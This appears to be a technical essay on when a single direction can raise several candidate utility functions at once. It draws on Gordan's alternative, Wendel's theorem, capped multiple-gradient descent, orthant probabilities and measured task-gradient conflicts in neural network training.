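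The critic also suggested that Bob might change his view with better information and more reflection, which the proposal would allow for. The opponent replied that the argument needs only one person who would keep that view, and that Bob's is a simple moral reaction with no factual error to correct. The critic then accepted the argument for the original baseline but proposed a different baseline, in which the AI already exists and does nothing, so Bob could no longer object to its existence. The opponent answered with a second Bob, who doesn't regard a completely inactive AI as an agent and therefore objects as soon as it acts without punishing Dave.

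Another suggestion was that a superintelligent AI would have so many possible actions that some would surely suit everyone. This argument works when utility functions are nearly opposite, but more options do not help if one person insists on something that another refuses.

The argument is valid if people like Bob exist and each person has a veto. In a population of billions the first assumption is plausible, though it is hard to check whether a stated objection is unconditional. Bob's utility drops as soon as an unacceptable AI takes control, so the argument concerns a discrete choice and has little bearing on small changes to an existing world. Someone unsure about her own values is in a different position, because she need not count Bob's values among her candidates. Economic models often exclude people like Bob by assumption. In Ahmad and Stern's analysis, a household's gain from a tax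 reform depends only on its own purchases, so no household can object to another's gain.

### All candidates within an angle of a central one

One way to keep opposites out is to include only candidates that broadly agree with a central one. Let c be the central candidate's gradient, and let the set contain every candidate whose gradient is within an angle θ of c, where θ is less than 90 degrees.

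If v is at an angle α to c, the candidate gradient furthest in angle from v is the one tilted by θ from c, directly away from v. Its angle to v is α + θ, so v raises every candidate exactly when α is less than 90° − θ. The improvement cone is therefore circular, with c at its centre and a half-angle of 90° − θ. Moving along c always raises every candidate. If all the gradients have length one, every candidate rises along c at a rate of at least cos θ, and no other direction guarantees a higher rate.

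The share of directions in this cone nevertheless falls quickly as dimensions are added. With β = 90° − θ, the share is the integral of sin^(d−2) t from 0 to β, divided by the same integral from 0 to 180°. Substituting sin t = sin β · sin s shows that the first integral is at most sin^(d−1) β times the integral of sin^(d−2) s from 0 to 90°, which is half of the full integral. Since sin β = cos θ,

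share ≤ ½ (cos θ)^(d−1).

For θ = 30° the values are:

| Dimensions d | Share of directions that raise every candidate | Upper bound | Guaranteed rate along c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 43% | 0.87 |
| 3 | 25% | 38% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 5.9% | 14% | 0.87 |
| 100 | about 5 in 100 million | about 3 in 10 million | 0.87 |

Directions that raise every candidate can be very rare even when one of them guarantees a large improvement. In 100 dimensions, a random direction would almost never raise every candidate, but someone who knew c could follow it and raise each one at no less than 87% of its own maximum rate.

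A direction can improve every candidate even when some pairs of candidates conflict. With θ = 60°, two gradients can be up to 120° apart, so following one may lower the other, but moving along c still raises both at a rate of at least 0.5. At θ = 90°, the family contains exact opposites and this guarantee fails. An angle bound can also help someone decide when to stop following the central utility function.

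In three or more dimensions, this family has infinitely many extreme rays, because every gradient at exactly θ from c is extreme. All the candidates closer to c are redundant.

### Responses to a lone veto

Suppose that 99 candidates share some improving directions, but none of those directions improves the hundredth. We could exclude the hundredth and choose a direction that improves the other 99, but we would then have no protection if the excluded candidate is the right one. If its gradient is exactly opposite to the chosen direction, its utility falls as fast as possible.

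Gordan's weights do not identify which candidate to exclude. In an exactly opposed pair, removing either member ends the deadlock, and in the earlier three-gradient example, removing any one of the three restores a common improving direction. Excluding a candidate therefore requires some other reason, such as evidence against a theory of value. Excluding it only because it blocks the others assumes that it is wrong. The angle bound's guarantee similarly depends on how good the reasons are for trusting the central candidate. The opponent in the forum debate favoured giving each person special influence over preferences that refer to them. Dave would then have a say over Bob's wish to see him punished, and Bob would lose his absolute veto.

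### Accepting near-unanimity

A second response is to accept any step that raises, say, 99 of 100 candidates. If each candidate is equally likely to be right, a single step has a 99% chance of being an improvement. But the rule doesn't limit how far the remaining candidate can fall, and a different candidate may lose at each step.

Accepting every step that raises most of the candidate utilities can end up lowering all of them. Suppose three candidates have gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and we accept any step that raises at least two of them. The steps (1, 1, −3), (1, −3, 1) and (−3, 1, 1) all qualify, but they add up to (−1, −1, −1), which lowers all three. The same can happen with 100 candidates in 100 dimensions. If each of 100 steps raises 99 utilities by 1 and lowers a different one by 100, every utility ends up 1 lower than it began.

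Unlike full unanimity, near-unanimity therefore neither protects each candidate nor prevents such reversals. Ignoring the same candidate at every step would prevent the reversal for the others, but that is the same as excluding that candidate.

### Capping each candidate's weight

Hu and colleagues propose a third response, which caps the weights in the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). Ordinary MGDA moves along p, the shortest weighted average of the gradients. If two gradients are opposite and equally long, a weight of one half on each makes this average zero, and the algorithm stops. Capped MGDA uses the shortest weighted average in which no weight exceeds a cap C. If nine candidates have gradient g and one has −g, this average is (1 − 2C)g for any cap between 0.1 and 0.5. With C = 0.2 it is 0.6g, so nine utilities rise and the tenth falls.

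Let C = 1/n for a whole number n, and let q be the capped average. The allowed averages form a convex set, so the nearest-point argument behind Gordan's theorem applies again and gives q·x ≥ |q|² for every allowed average x. Equal weights on any n candidates are allowed, so unless q is zero, any n candidates gain on average, and at most n − 1 candidates fail to rise. Losses are also limited, because any one candidate's loss must be smaller than the combined gains of any n − 1 others.

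The cap requires comparing gains and losses across candidates, so the utility functions need a common unit, which unanimity did not require. The cap must also be below one half, because otherwise two opposite gradients of equal length can each have half the weight and cancel.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on federated learning, in which several clients train a shared model without pooling their data. Ten clients trained an image classifier, and in every round an attacker added a gradient opposite to that of a randomly chosen client, plus a little noise. After 1,000 rounds, average test accuracy was 21.1% with MGDA, 51.5% with a cap of 0.1, and 54.1% in a baseline without an attacker. Smaller caps gave higher accuracy but larger conflicts with individual gradients. Clipping MGDA's weights after computing them worked less well than building the cap into the optimisation.

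The test shows that a cap can stop an attacker from halting progress. It is weaker evidence about moral or personal uncertainty, where the dissenting candidate might be right. A cap of 0.1 is also so tight for eleven gradients, including the attacker's, that the result is close to a plain average, and the guarantee can hold even if nine of the eleven utilities don't rise.

Two other methods in the same test reached 51.1% and 51.5% while choosing only directions in the dual cone, which guarantees that no candidate falls to first order. These methods don't require every candidate to rise. When two gradients are exactly opposed, directions in the dual cone leave those two candidates unchanged to first order but can still raise others.

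## Why can more dimensions help?

The gradients (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) leave no direction in the plane that raises all three candidate utilities. Suppose a third coordinate becomes available, such as spending on a third programme, and each candidate values it a little:

g_1 = (1, 0, 0.2), g_2 = (−0.6, 0.8, 0.2), g_3 = (−0.6, −0.8, 0.1).

Moving along (0, 0, 1) raises the three utilities at rates of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The candidates still differ on the first two programmes, but the move does not change either of them.

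All three utilities can rise even if one of them decreases with spending on the new programme. If the third gradient were (−0.6, −0.8, −0.1), the direction (−1, −2, 11) would raise the three utilities at rates of 1.2, 1.2 and 1.1. The extra spending on the new programme would lower the third utility at a rate of 1.1, but the cuts to the other two programmes would raise it at a rate of 2.2.

Almost any third coordinates would give the three candidates a common improving direction. The first two coordinates cancel only with weights in the proportions 0.375, 0.3125 and 0.3125, so the three lack such a direction only if the same weights also cancel the third coordinates. If the first two candidates have 0.2 as their third coordinate, this happens only when the third candidate has exactly −0.44.

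A new coordinate also can't remove a common improving direction that already exists, because a move can always leave the new coordinate unchanged.

### Linearly independent gradients

Gradients are linearly independent if no weights, positive or negative, make them sum to zero, except when every weight is zero. This rules out the non-negative cancelling weights in Gordan's alternative, so linearly independent gradients always have a common improving direction. We can find one by solving k equations:

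g_i·v = 1 for every i.

The equations have a solution v that is a weighted sum of the gradients, v = c_1g_1 + … + c_kg_k. For a v of this form, the equations become Mc = (1, …, 1), where M is the k-by-k table of dot products g_i·g_j. If Mc = 0 for some c, then c·Mc = |c_1g_1 + … + c_kg_k|² is also zero, so the weighted sum is zero and, because the gradients are independent, every c_i is zero. Because M is square and Mc = 0 only when c = 0, the system has exactly one solution c for every right-hand side, including (1, …, 1).

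In the two-gradient example, M has rows (1, −0.6) and (−0.6, 1). The solution is c = (2.5, 2.5), which gives v = (1, 2). This is the direction from the earlier table along which both utilities rose at a rate of 1. For the three gradients at the start of this section, v is about (−0.19, −0.37, 5.93). It raises each utility at a rate of about 0.168 per unit of distance, whereas (0, 0, 1) guarantees only 0.1.

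When the gradients are independent, the right-hand sides can be any numbers, not just 1. We can therefore choose the rate at which each utility changes, for example raising the first utility twice as fast as the second and leaving the third unchanged. But v may have to be very long, which makes the rates per unit of distance small.

At most d vectors can be linearly independent in d dimensions. When k ≤ d, the k gradients are linearly dependent only if one lies exactly in the subspace that the others span, as when two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. If the gradients have a continuous joint distribution, this has probability 0. Linearly independent gradients always have a common improving direction, so one exists with probability 1.

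With one more candidate, k = d + 1, so the gradients must be dependent. Apart from coincidences, they have only one set of cancelling weights, up to a common multiple. These weights block every common direction only if they all have the same sign. Reversing a gradient reverses the sign of its weight, so if each gradient is as likely to point one way as the other, independently of the rest, the probability that all the signs match is 2 in 2^(d+1), or 2^(−d).

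Four random gradients in three dimensions have a 7/8 chance of sharing an improving direction. The statistician L. J. Savage worked this out when someone challenged him to find the probability that four random points on a sphere lie in one hemisphere. J. G. Wendel learned of the problem from Savage and published the general answer in 1962.

### Wendel's theorem

The general answer follows from a formula for C(k, d), the number of regions into which the k boundaries cut the space. Remove one boundary and put it back. The other k − 1 boundaries make C(k − 1, d) regions, and each of the C(k − 1, d − 1) pieces of the returning boundary splits one region in two. So

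C(k, d) = C(k − 1, d) + C(k − 1, d − 1).

A single boundary always makes two regions, and in one dimension there are only ever two regions, one on each side of the origin. Write (n choose j) for the number of ways to pick j items from n. The solution is then

C(k, d) = 2 × [(k−1 choose 0) + (k−1 choose 1) + … + (k−1 choose d−1)].

In *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, Cover and Efron credit the two- and three-dimensional cases to Jakob Steiner (1826) and the general formula to Ludwig Schläfli.

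Each region is the improvement cone for one choice of signs, so C(k, d) of the 2^k choices allow a common improving direction and the rest don't. The three-gradient example in the plane has six regions and eight choices. The two choices with no common improving direction are the original gradients and all three reversed. Reversing only one or two of the gradients would create a common improving direction.

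If the gradients are random and symmetric, all 2^k choices are equally likely. Wendel's theorem follows:

probability of a common improving direction = 2^−(k−1) × [(k−1 choose 0) + … + (k−1 choose d−1)].

The conditions are the two that Cover and Efron used for extreme rays: symmetry under reversal and linear independence of any d gradients. Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026), in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, note that the gradients don't have to be statistically independent. Their lengths don't matter either.

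| Dimensions d | k = d | k = d + 1 | k = 1.5d | k = 2d | k = 3d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 19% |
| 4 | 100% | 94% | 81% | 50% | 11% |
| 10 | 100% | 99.9% | 91% | 50% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 100% | almost 100% | over 99.99% | 50% | about 3 in a billion |

With 10 dimensions and 30 candidates, for example, the probability is about 3%. Adding 20 dimensions would raise it to 100%.

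The formula also gives the probability that k − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most d − 1 heads. Wendel noticed a version of this but could not find a direct link between the two problems. The new proof by Kabluchko and Tarasov comes close to providing one. They let the gradients move continuously and count how many of the 2^k choices of sign allow a common direction. The count could change only when d of the gradients become linearly dependent. At that moment, for every choice that gains a common direction, the choice with the signs of those d gradients reversed loses one. The count therefore never changes and can be calculated from one convenient set of gradients.

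One construction uses gradients of the form (1, t, t², …, t^(d−1)), for k increasing values of t. The dot product of such a gradient with a direction v is a polynomial in t of degree at most d − 1, with the coordinates of v as coefficients, so its sign changes at most d − 1 times. With two dimensions, the polynomial is a straight line, which crosses zero at most once. A list of k signs, one per gradient, therefore allows a common direction exactly when the sign changes in at most d − 1 of the k − 1 gaps between neighbours. In a random list, each gap independently contains a change with probability one half.

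### Two candidates per dimension

When k = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, so getting at most d − 1 heads means getting at least d tails. That is as likely as getting at least d heads, so the probability is exactly one half. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) states the equivalent result that 2d symmetric random vectors are needed for their convex hull to contain the origin with a probability of at least one half.

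In high dimensions, the probability falls sharply around this point, because the proportion of heads varies less as the number of tosses grows. In 100 dimensions, it falls from about 90% with 183 candidates to about 10% with 219. In 10,000 dimensions, the same fall happens within about 1% of 20,000 candidates.

Wendel's theorem does not cover gradients whose entries take only a few values, such as +1 and −1, because these can coincide or cancel exactly. Two random gradients with entries of +1 and −1 are exact opposites a quarter of the time in two dimensions, but only about once in a million pairs in 20 dimensions. *On the Probability That Convex Hull of Random Points Contains the Origin* (Tikhomirov, 2023) proves that such coincidences matter very little when there are many dimensions. The result applies to more than d independent vectors in d dimensions, whose coordinates are independent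 draws from one symmetric distribution with a fixed variance and tails about as thin as a normal distribution's. Compared with Wendel's formula, coincidences can only lower the chance of a common improving direction, by at most 2e^(−cd), where the positive constant c depends only on the tails.

Wendel's formula assumes symmetry, which is pessimistic. *The minimum neighborliness of a random polytope* (2023) cites a generalisation by Wagner and Welzl that gives an upper bound on the chance that the hull of independent draws from one distribution contains the origin. The distribution need not be symmetric, but every flat boundary through the origin must have probability zero. Symmetric distributions reach the bound, so Wendel's formula gives the lowest possible chance of a common improving direction for such draws. The chance is higher if the candidates lean towards agreement.

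### Nearly orthogonal gradients

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.001 when d is a million. When gradients are this close to orthogonal, their sum is often a common improving direction, so we don't need to solve any equations to find one.

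Suppose all the gradients have length one, and let s be their sum. Then

g_i·s = 1 + (the sum of the cosines between g_i and the other k − 1 gradients).

If every pairwise cosine is greater than −1/(k − 1), each gradient's cosines with the other k − 1 gradients add up to more than −1, so g_i·s is positive for every candidate. We can't lower this threshold in general, because k unit vectors whose pairwise cosines all equal −1/(k − 1) sum to zero. Three such vectors are 120 degrees apart in a plane, and four point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. In the blocked three-gradient example, two of the cosines are −0.6, below the threshold of −0.5.

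This test gets stricter as candidates are added. With 101 candidates, every cosine must be above −0.01. But the sum can still raise every utility when the test fails. For example, among 1,000 random unit gradients in a million dimensions, the lowest of the half a million pairwise cosines will be around −0.005, well below the threshold of about −0.001. For any one gradient, however, the positive and negative cosines largely cancel, so g_i·s is 1 give or take about 0.03. The sum therefore raises all 1,000 utilities.

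It doesn't raise them quickly. If the gradients have length one and are exactly at right angles, the squared length of a weighted average is w_1² + … + w_k². This is smallest when all the weights are 1/k, so the best guaranteed rate is

γ = 1/√k.

With 100 candidates, each utility could rise at a rate of 1 on its own, but no direction raises all of them at a rate above 0.1. The rate is lower because one step is divided among 100 unrelated aims. No two utilities conflict, and adding more dimensions doesn't help.

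### Dimensions that do not count

Extra dimensions make no difference if no candidate depends on them. If every gradient is zero in the new coordinate, any weights that cancelled the old gradients still cancel the new ones. Only the dimensions that the gradients span matter. With 20 candidates in 1,000 dimensions, Wendel's theorem gives a 100% probability that some direction improves them all. If all 20 gradients lie in the same five-dimensional subspace, and are symmetrically distributed within it, the probability is just under 1%.

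Constraints can also remove dimensions. If the total budget for d programmes is fixed, we can choose only d − 1 of the amounts freely. In the earlier budget example with two programmes, we can choose only how much to move from one to the other, and any shift that improves one candidate utility function worsens the other. A third programme would add a second dimension, and some change in the budget would then usually improve both candidates.

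Real candidates are seldom unrelated. Suppose half of them have gradients close to some vector a, the other half have gradients close to −a, and each differs from ±a by an individual part of length 0.01. If these parts point in unrelated directions and there are enough dimensions, the gradients are linearly independent and a common improving direction exists. But averaging one gradient from each side cancels a and leaves a vector no longer than 0.01, so no direction can improve every candidate at a rate above 0.01. Small errors in the gradients could make such a direction impossible to find. Theories of value that disagree on one large question and differ slightly on many small ones would have gradients like these.

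All of these results concern the gradients at a single point, and that point isn't random if someone has already been improving things. At a Pareto-optimal point where moves in every direction are available, the gradients are linearly dependent, even with a billion dimensions and only two candidate utility functions.

### Many tasks in one neural network

Neural networks provide measured gradients in very high dimensions. The coordinates are the network's parameters, and each training task has its own loss, a measure of error. If we treat a lower loss as a higher utility, each task corresponds to one candidate utility function.

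Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *PiKE*, measured such gradients while training two language models from scratch, one with a billion parameters on text in six languages and one with 750 million on six kinds of English text. The cosines between the tasks' gradients started high and then fell. They seldom dropped below −0.1 for the languages and stayed mostly positive for the English text. With six tasks, a small enough step along the sum of the normalised gradients improves every task if all the cosines are above −0.2, so it would have done so whenever they were all above −0.1. A theorem by Li and colleagues guaranteeing that joint training lowers the total loss uses effectively the same threshold when the tasks have equal weight.

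Robot tasks show less agreement. *MorphAct* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared gradients for 65 tasks at one point in the training of a robot-control model. About 48% of the cosines between different tasks' gradients were negative. A step that improved one task raised the loss on 22 to 46 of the other 64, with a median of 32.

Unrelated gradients would give roughly these results, since following one helps about half of the others and harms the rest. The results don't show that the 65 tasks lack a common improving direction. Part of the disagreement is also noise, because gradients from two batches of data for the same task had a negative cosine about 40% of the time.

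*Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) reports gradients for 112 robot tasks that are even closer to orthogonal. The mean cosine between tasks was between −0.0002 and 0.0042. The length of the combined gradient was about 10 to 11% of the sum of the individual gradients' lengths, compared with 1/√112, or 9.4%, for 112 orthogonal gradients of equal length. A few tasks could still lose, because some pairs can conflict strongly even when the mean cosine is close to zero.

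*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) suggests that extra width may also help by reducing competition between tasks for the same parameters. In its experiments, wide models learned both common and rare tasks, while narrow ones did not. This concerns what a network can learn over a whole training run, so it is only loosely related to the number of dimensions at a single point.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on four tasks

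In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce worked solutions, here written by stronger models. Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and rewards the good ones. The researchers used each method to train a separate copy on each of four tasks (mathematics, science, logic puzzles and coding), and tested every copy on all four. They then subtracted the original parameters from each copy's trained parameters to get its update vector.

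| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in accuracy on the trained task | +4.0 points | +6.8 points |
| Average change on the three untrained tasks | −5.1 points | +2.3 points |
| Size of the cosine between updates for different tasks | 0.1 to 1 | about 0.00001 |
| Average length of the update | 7.4 | 0.03 |

Individual results vary widely around the averages. Fine-tuning on science cut accuracy on the logic puzzles from 31% to 10%, while fine-tuning on coding left puzzle accuracy unchanged and improved science by 3.5 points. Under reinforcement learning, the only untrained task that got worse was mathematics, which fell 0.4 points after training on coding.

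Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the near-orthogonal updates of reinforcement learning. A cosine of 0.00001 is about what two random directions in 1.5 billion dimensions would have. They suggest that the updates are near-orthogonal because of how the algorithm weights answers. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and the algorithm weights each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. These weights add up to zero, so any component that the gradients of all 16 answers share cancels out. Fine-tuning keeps this component, which can make updates for different tasks overlap.

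However, the cosines are between whole training updates, each the result of many steps, rather than between gradients at one point. To first order, the effect of one task's update on another task depends on the dot product of that update with the other task's gradient, which the cosine between two updates doesn't measure.

A cosine close to 1 is also an odd way to explain conflict. If two updates point almost the same way and each improves its own task to first order, each should improve the other's task as well. Some of the fine-tuning updates, such as those for mathematics and coding, did point in opposite directions. But the fine-tuning updates were about 250 times as long, so the gradients may have changed over that distance. The two methods also used different learning rates and mostly different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the angles.

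Zhu and colleagues also trained all the parameters of the same model separately on each task and added the four updates together. The combined update improved on the original model in all six tests when they trained with reinforcement learning, but did worse than the original in all six when they used supervised fine-tuning. At least as measured by these tests, the four reinforcement-learning updates therefore had a common improving direction that stayed an improvement over the full length of their sum.

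Reinforcement learning doesn't always avoid conflict. Zhu and colleagues trained a model on logic games such as Sudoku and mazes, then merged it with the mathematics model. The merged model scored 4.0% lower on mathematics than the mathematics model and 6.0% lower on the games than the games model. Merging the games model with the coding model lowered scores by 3.3% on coding and 4.9% on the games.

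## How fast do random directions stop qualifying as utilities are added?

The methods in the previous section start from known gradients. Someone who doesn't know the gradients could still make a small change at random and check whether every candidate utility rises. With one candidate, a random change raises it half the time, and each unrelated candidate added halves the chance that all of them rise.

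Suppose the gradients are independent of one another, and each is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. For any fixed direction v, each g_i·v is then positive with probability 1/2, so

probability that v raises all k candidates = 2^−k.

The chance that a random direction improves every candidate is 1 in 1,024 for ten candidates, about one in a million for 20 and about 8 in 10^31 for 100. It does not depend on the number of dimensions. For two candidates it is 25%, which is the average of the earlier formula 1/2 − φ/360 when angles above and below 90 degrees are equally likely.

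If v lowers every candidate, −v raises them all, so testing both doubles the chance of finding a direction that qualifies. This helps little, because almost every direction raises some candidates and lowers others. With ten candidates, there are 1,024 possible patterns of rises and falls, and in only two of them do all ten move the same way. Accepting any v that raises at least nine of the ten increases the chance that v qualifies only from 1 in 1,024 to 11 in 1,024.

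### Certain to exist, almost impossible to hit

Extra dimensions make a common improving direction more likely to exist, as Wendel's theorem shows, and yet they don't affect the chance of hitting one. In *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, Cover and Efron explain why. The k boundaries cut the space into C(k, d) regions. (This is the count of regions from the earlier sections, not a binomial coefficient.) If a common improving direction exists, the improvement cone is equally likely to be any one of these regions. However unequal the regions are, their shares add up to 1, so the average share is 1/C(k, d). Therefore

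2^−k = [C(k, d) / 2^k] × [1 / C(k, d)].

The first factor is the probability that the improvement cone is non-empty, and the second is its average share of directions when it is. An extra dimension raises the first factor and lowers the second in the same proportion. For 20 candidates:

| Dimensions d | Chance that some direction raises all 20 | Average share of such directions, if any exist |
|---|---|---|
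| 2 | 0.004% | 1 in 40 |
| 3 | 0.04% | 1 in 382 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 1 in 10,072 |
| 10 | 50% | 1 in 524,288 |
| 15 | 99% | 1 in 1,038,504 |
| 20 or more | 100% | 1 in 1,048,576 |

In the plane, 20 random gradients almost never have a common improving direction, but when they do, the directions that improve every utility form a wedge 9 degrees wide on average. In 20 dimensions, 20 random gradients always have common improving directions, but a random direction is one of them only about once in a million tries.

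Cover and Efron prove the result for v drawn from any distribution with a probability density, so v doesn't have to be uniformly random. Changing the units of the coordinates changes the share of directions that qualify for a particular set of gradients, as in the first section, but it doesn't change this average.

The clearest case is k gradients at right angles to one another. If we use them as the first k coordinate axes, a direction improves every candidate when its first k coordinates are all positive. These directions form one of 2^k cones of equal size, so a random direction qualifies with probability 1/2^k, even though the cone is wide enough to contain directions almost 90 degrees apart. With 100 such gradients, adding them gives a direction that improves every candidate, but finding one by testing a billion random directions per second would take about 40 trillion years on average.

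A random direction that improves every utility is also likely to improve them slowly, because in many dimensions it is usually almost at right angles to every gradient. With ten orthogonal gradients of length one in a million dimensions, the slowest-improving utility rises at a rate of only about 0.0001 on average along such a direction, compared with 0.32 along the best direction.

A direction that raises every utility is far easier to find if we measure how fast each utility changes, rather than only whether it rises. With k utilities, we can try k random directions and record each utility's rate of change along each one. If the gradients are linearly independent, the resulting k-by-k table is invertible with probability 1, so we can solve for a combination of the trial directions that raises every utility at the same rate. For 100 candidates, this takes 100 trials and some algebra instead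 of around 10^30 trials. The solution may combine large multiples of the trial directions that nearly cancel, in which case small measurement errors can produce a direction that fails to raise every utility.

### Correlated gradients

Plausible candidates usually agree on something, so their gradients are not independent. For any fixed gradients, the share of directions that raise all the candidates depends only on the angles between the gradients. If v has independent standard normal coordinates, every direction is equally likely. The slopes g_i·v are then jointly normal, and the correlation between any two equals the cosine of the angle between their gradients. The share is therefore the probability that k correlated normal variables are all positive, which is called an orthant probability.

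Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, give the classical formulas for two and three variables. The formula for two is equivalent to 1/2 − φ/360. For three, with pairwise cosines ρ_12, ρ_13 and ρ_23 and angles in radians, it is

share = 1/8 + (arcsin ρ_12 + arcsin ρ_13 + arcsin ρ_23) / 4π.

In the blocked three-gradient example, the cosines are −0.6, −0.6 and −0.28. Their arcsines sum to exactly −π/2, so the share is zero, in agreement with Gordan's alternative. Adding the third coordinate from the previous section raises the share to about 1.1%. No known closed formula covers every case with four or more variables.

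If every pair of gradients has the same cosine ρ, and ρ is at least 0, one integral is enough. For gradients of length one, the slopes then have the same joint distribution as

√ρ·Z + √(1 − ρ)·e_i,

where Z and e_1 to e_k are independent standard normal variables. Z measures how well the direction suits what the candidates have in common, and e_i measures how well it suits the rest of candidate i's gradient. Once Z is fixed, the candidates rise or fall independently, each rising with probability Φ(Z√(ρ/(1 − ρ))), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Averaging over Z gives

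share = (1/√(2π)) ∫ Φ(x√(ρ/(1 − ρ)))^k e^(−x²/2) dx,

with x running over all real numbers. Kabluchko and Zaporozhets (2017), in *Absorption probabilities for Gaussian polytopes and regular spherical simplices*, list its exact values, including 2^−k at ρ = 0 and 1/(k + 1) at ρ = 1/2.

The second value follows from the equal weights of the common and individual parts at ρ = 1/2. All the candidates rise exactly when −Z is smaller than every one of e_1 to e_k. These k + 1 variables are independent and have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the smallest. With ten candidates, the share of directions that improve all of them is therefore 1/11, or about 9%, compared with 1/1,024 when the gradients are orthogonal.

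| Cosine between every pair | Share, 2 candidates | Share, 10 candidates | Share, 100 candidates | Best guaranteed rate, 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.1% | 8 in 10^31 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 0.7% | 2 in 100 million | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 29% | 2.7% | 0.01% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 43% | 31% | 20% | 0.95 |

Even a cosine of 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees, makes an enormous difference when there are 100 candidates. Pinasco and colleagues prove that for any fixed positive ρ, the share eventually falls like a power of k,

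k^(1 − 1/ρ),

apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent is −1 at ρ = 1/2, −3 at ρ = 1/4 and −9 at ρ = 0.1.

The exponent comes from the candidate that the direction suits worst. The lowest of k standard normal variables is around −√(2 ln k). All the slopes are positive only if the common part outweighs it, so Z must exceed about √((1 − ρ)/ρ) times √(2 ln k). The chance of that is roughly k^(−(1 − ρ)/ρ), which is the same power. The logarithmic factors matter at realistic sizes. At ρ = 1/4, going from 10 to 100 candidates cuts the share about 235-fold, whereas the power alone would cut it 1,000-fold.

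*Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* (2026) derives the same leading exponent for loans that default together, where each loan's default probability can be any fixed number between 0 and 1. The exponent therefore doesn't depend on each candidate utility having an even chance of rising.

Real cosines differ from pair to pair. Slepian's inequality, which *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) states in a general form, implies that increasing any cosine never lowers the share of directions that improve every utility. So if every cosine is at least 1/2, the share is at least 1/(k + 1). Any 100 gradients within 30 degrees of a central one meet this condition, because they are at most 60 degrees from each other. At least 1 in 101 directions therefore improves all 100 utilities, in any number of dimensions. The share was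 much smaller for the infinite family of all gradients within 30 degrees, at about 5 in 100 million when there were 100 dimensions.

The share of random directions that improve every utility can be large even when some pairs of gradients have negative cosines, if the gradients agree enough overall. *On the Approximability of Boolean Max-k-CSP* (2026) proves an exponential gain over 2^−k under a condition on the whole table of correlations. The condition is that the shortest combination of the unit gradients whose weights add up to 1, with negative weights allowed, is longer than 1/√k, its length when the gradients are orthogonal.

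A small amount of conflict between every pair reduces the share much more. The share falls to zero when the common cosine reaches its lowest possible value, −1/(k − 1), because the gradients then cancel. For ten candidates, this limit is −1/9, so the share drops from 1 in 1,024 to zero as the angles widen from 90 to about 96 degrees. Kabluchko and Zaporozhets show that close to the limit, the share is proportional to the (k − 1)/2 power of the cosine's distance from it. With ten candidates, halving that distance divides the share by about 23.

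### Finite steps and Fisher's geometric model

An infinitesimal step in a random direction has an even chance of improving any one candidate utility, but a finite step has a lower chance if the utility curves downwards. The biologist R. A. Fisher described this in 1930 with a geometric model of mutation, in which an organism is a point and its fitness depends only on its distance from a single optimum.

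Suppose the optimum is at distance R and we take a random step of length r, at an angle α to the direction of the optimum. The new squared distance is

R² − 2Rr cos α + r²,

which is less than R² only if cos α is greater than r/(2R). Since this cosine is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1/√d, the chance of improvement is about

Φ(−r√d / (2R)).

If a random step is one tenth as long as the distance to the optimum, the chance that it ends closer to the optimum is about 44% in 10 dimensions, 31% in 100, 6% in 1,000 and 3 in 10 million in 10,000 dimensions. The chance falls even with only one utility function, because in many dimensions most of a random step is at right angles to the straight line to the optimum, and moving that way increases the distance.

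With several candidates, the two effects multiply. Suppose there are ten optima, all at distance R from the starting point and in directions at right angles to one another. In 100 dimensions, a random step of length 0.1R has a 31% chance of improving any given candidate. Its chance of improving all ten is less than 1 in 100,000, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for an infinitesimal step.

A step has a nearly even chance of improving each candidate only if r is small compared with R/√d, but steps that short gain little when they succeed. With one optimum in many dimensions, a search that keeps only the successful steps makes the fastest average progress when r is about 1.2R/√d. About 27% of steps then succeed, and the average attempt covers a fraction 0.2/d of the remaining distance, or 0.2% in 100 dimensions. To maintain this rate, the steps have to shrink in proportion to R as the search approaches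 the optimum.

### Search with many objectives

Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of trial points, change them at random and select the better ones. When there are several objectives, "better" usually means better on at least one and worse on none. With ten unrelated objectives, a small random change makes a point better or worse in this sense only about 0.2% of the time. Otherwise, each point is better than the other on some objectives, so the algorithm can't use this comparison to choose between them.

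In a study submitted in 2003, Purshouse and Fleming tested components of one such algorithm, the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm, with many combinations of settings for how it mutates points and combines pairs of them. As the number of objectives grew, fewer settings worked well. The usual settings for combining points suited problems with few objectives but performed very poorly with many.

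For a general class of test problems with a single peak per objective, Schütze, Lara and Coello (2011), in *On the influence of the number of objectives on the hardness*, conjecture that an extra objective makes the problem harder, but not by enough to matter in practice. Their experiments support this. The effect is milder than the exponential increase in difficulty that the 2^−k law might suggest. Earlier studies had mainly counted how many points in a population were incomparable with one another. Schütze and colleagues argue that this count can mislead, and that the chance of improving the population matters more. They measure this chance partly by the size of the descent cones, which are improvement cones for objectives to be minimised.

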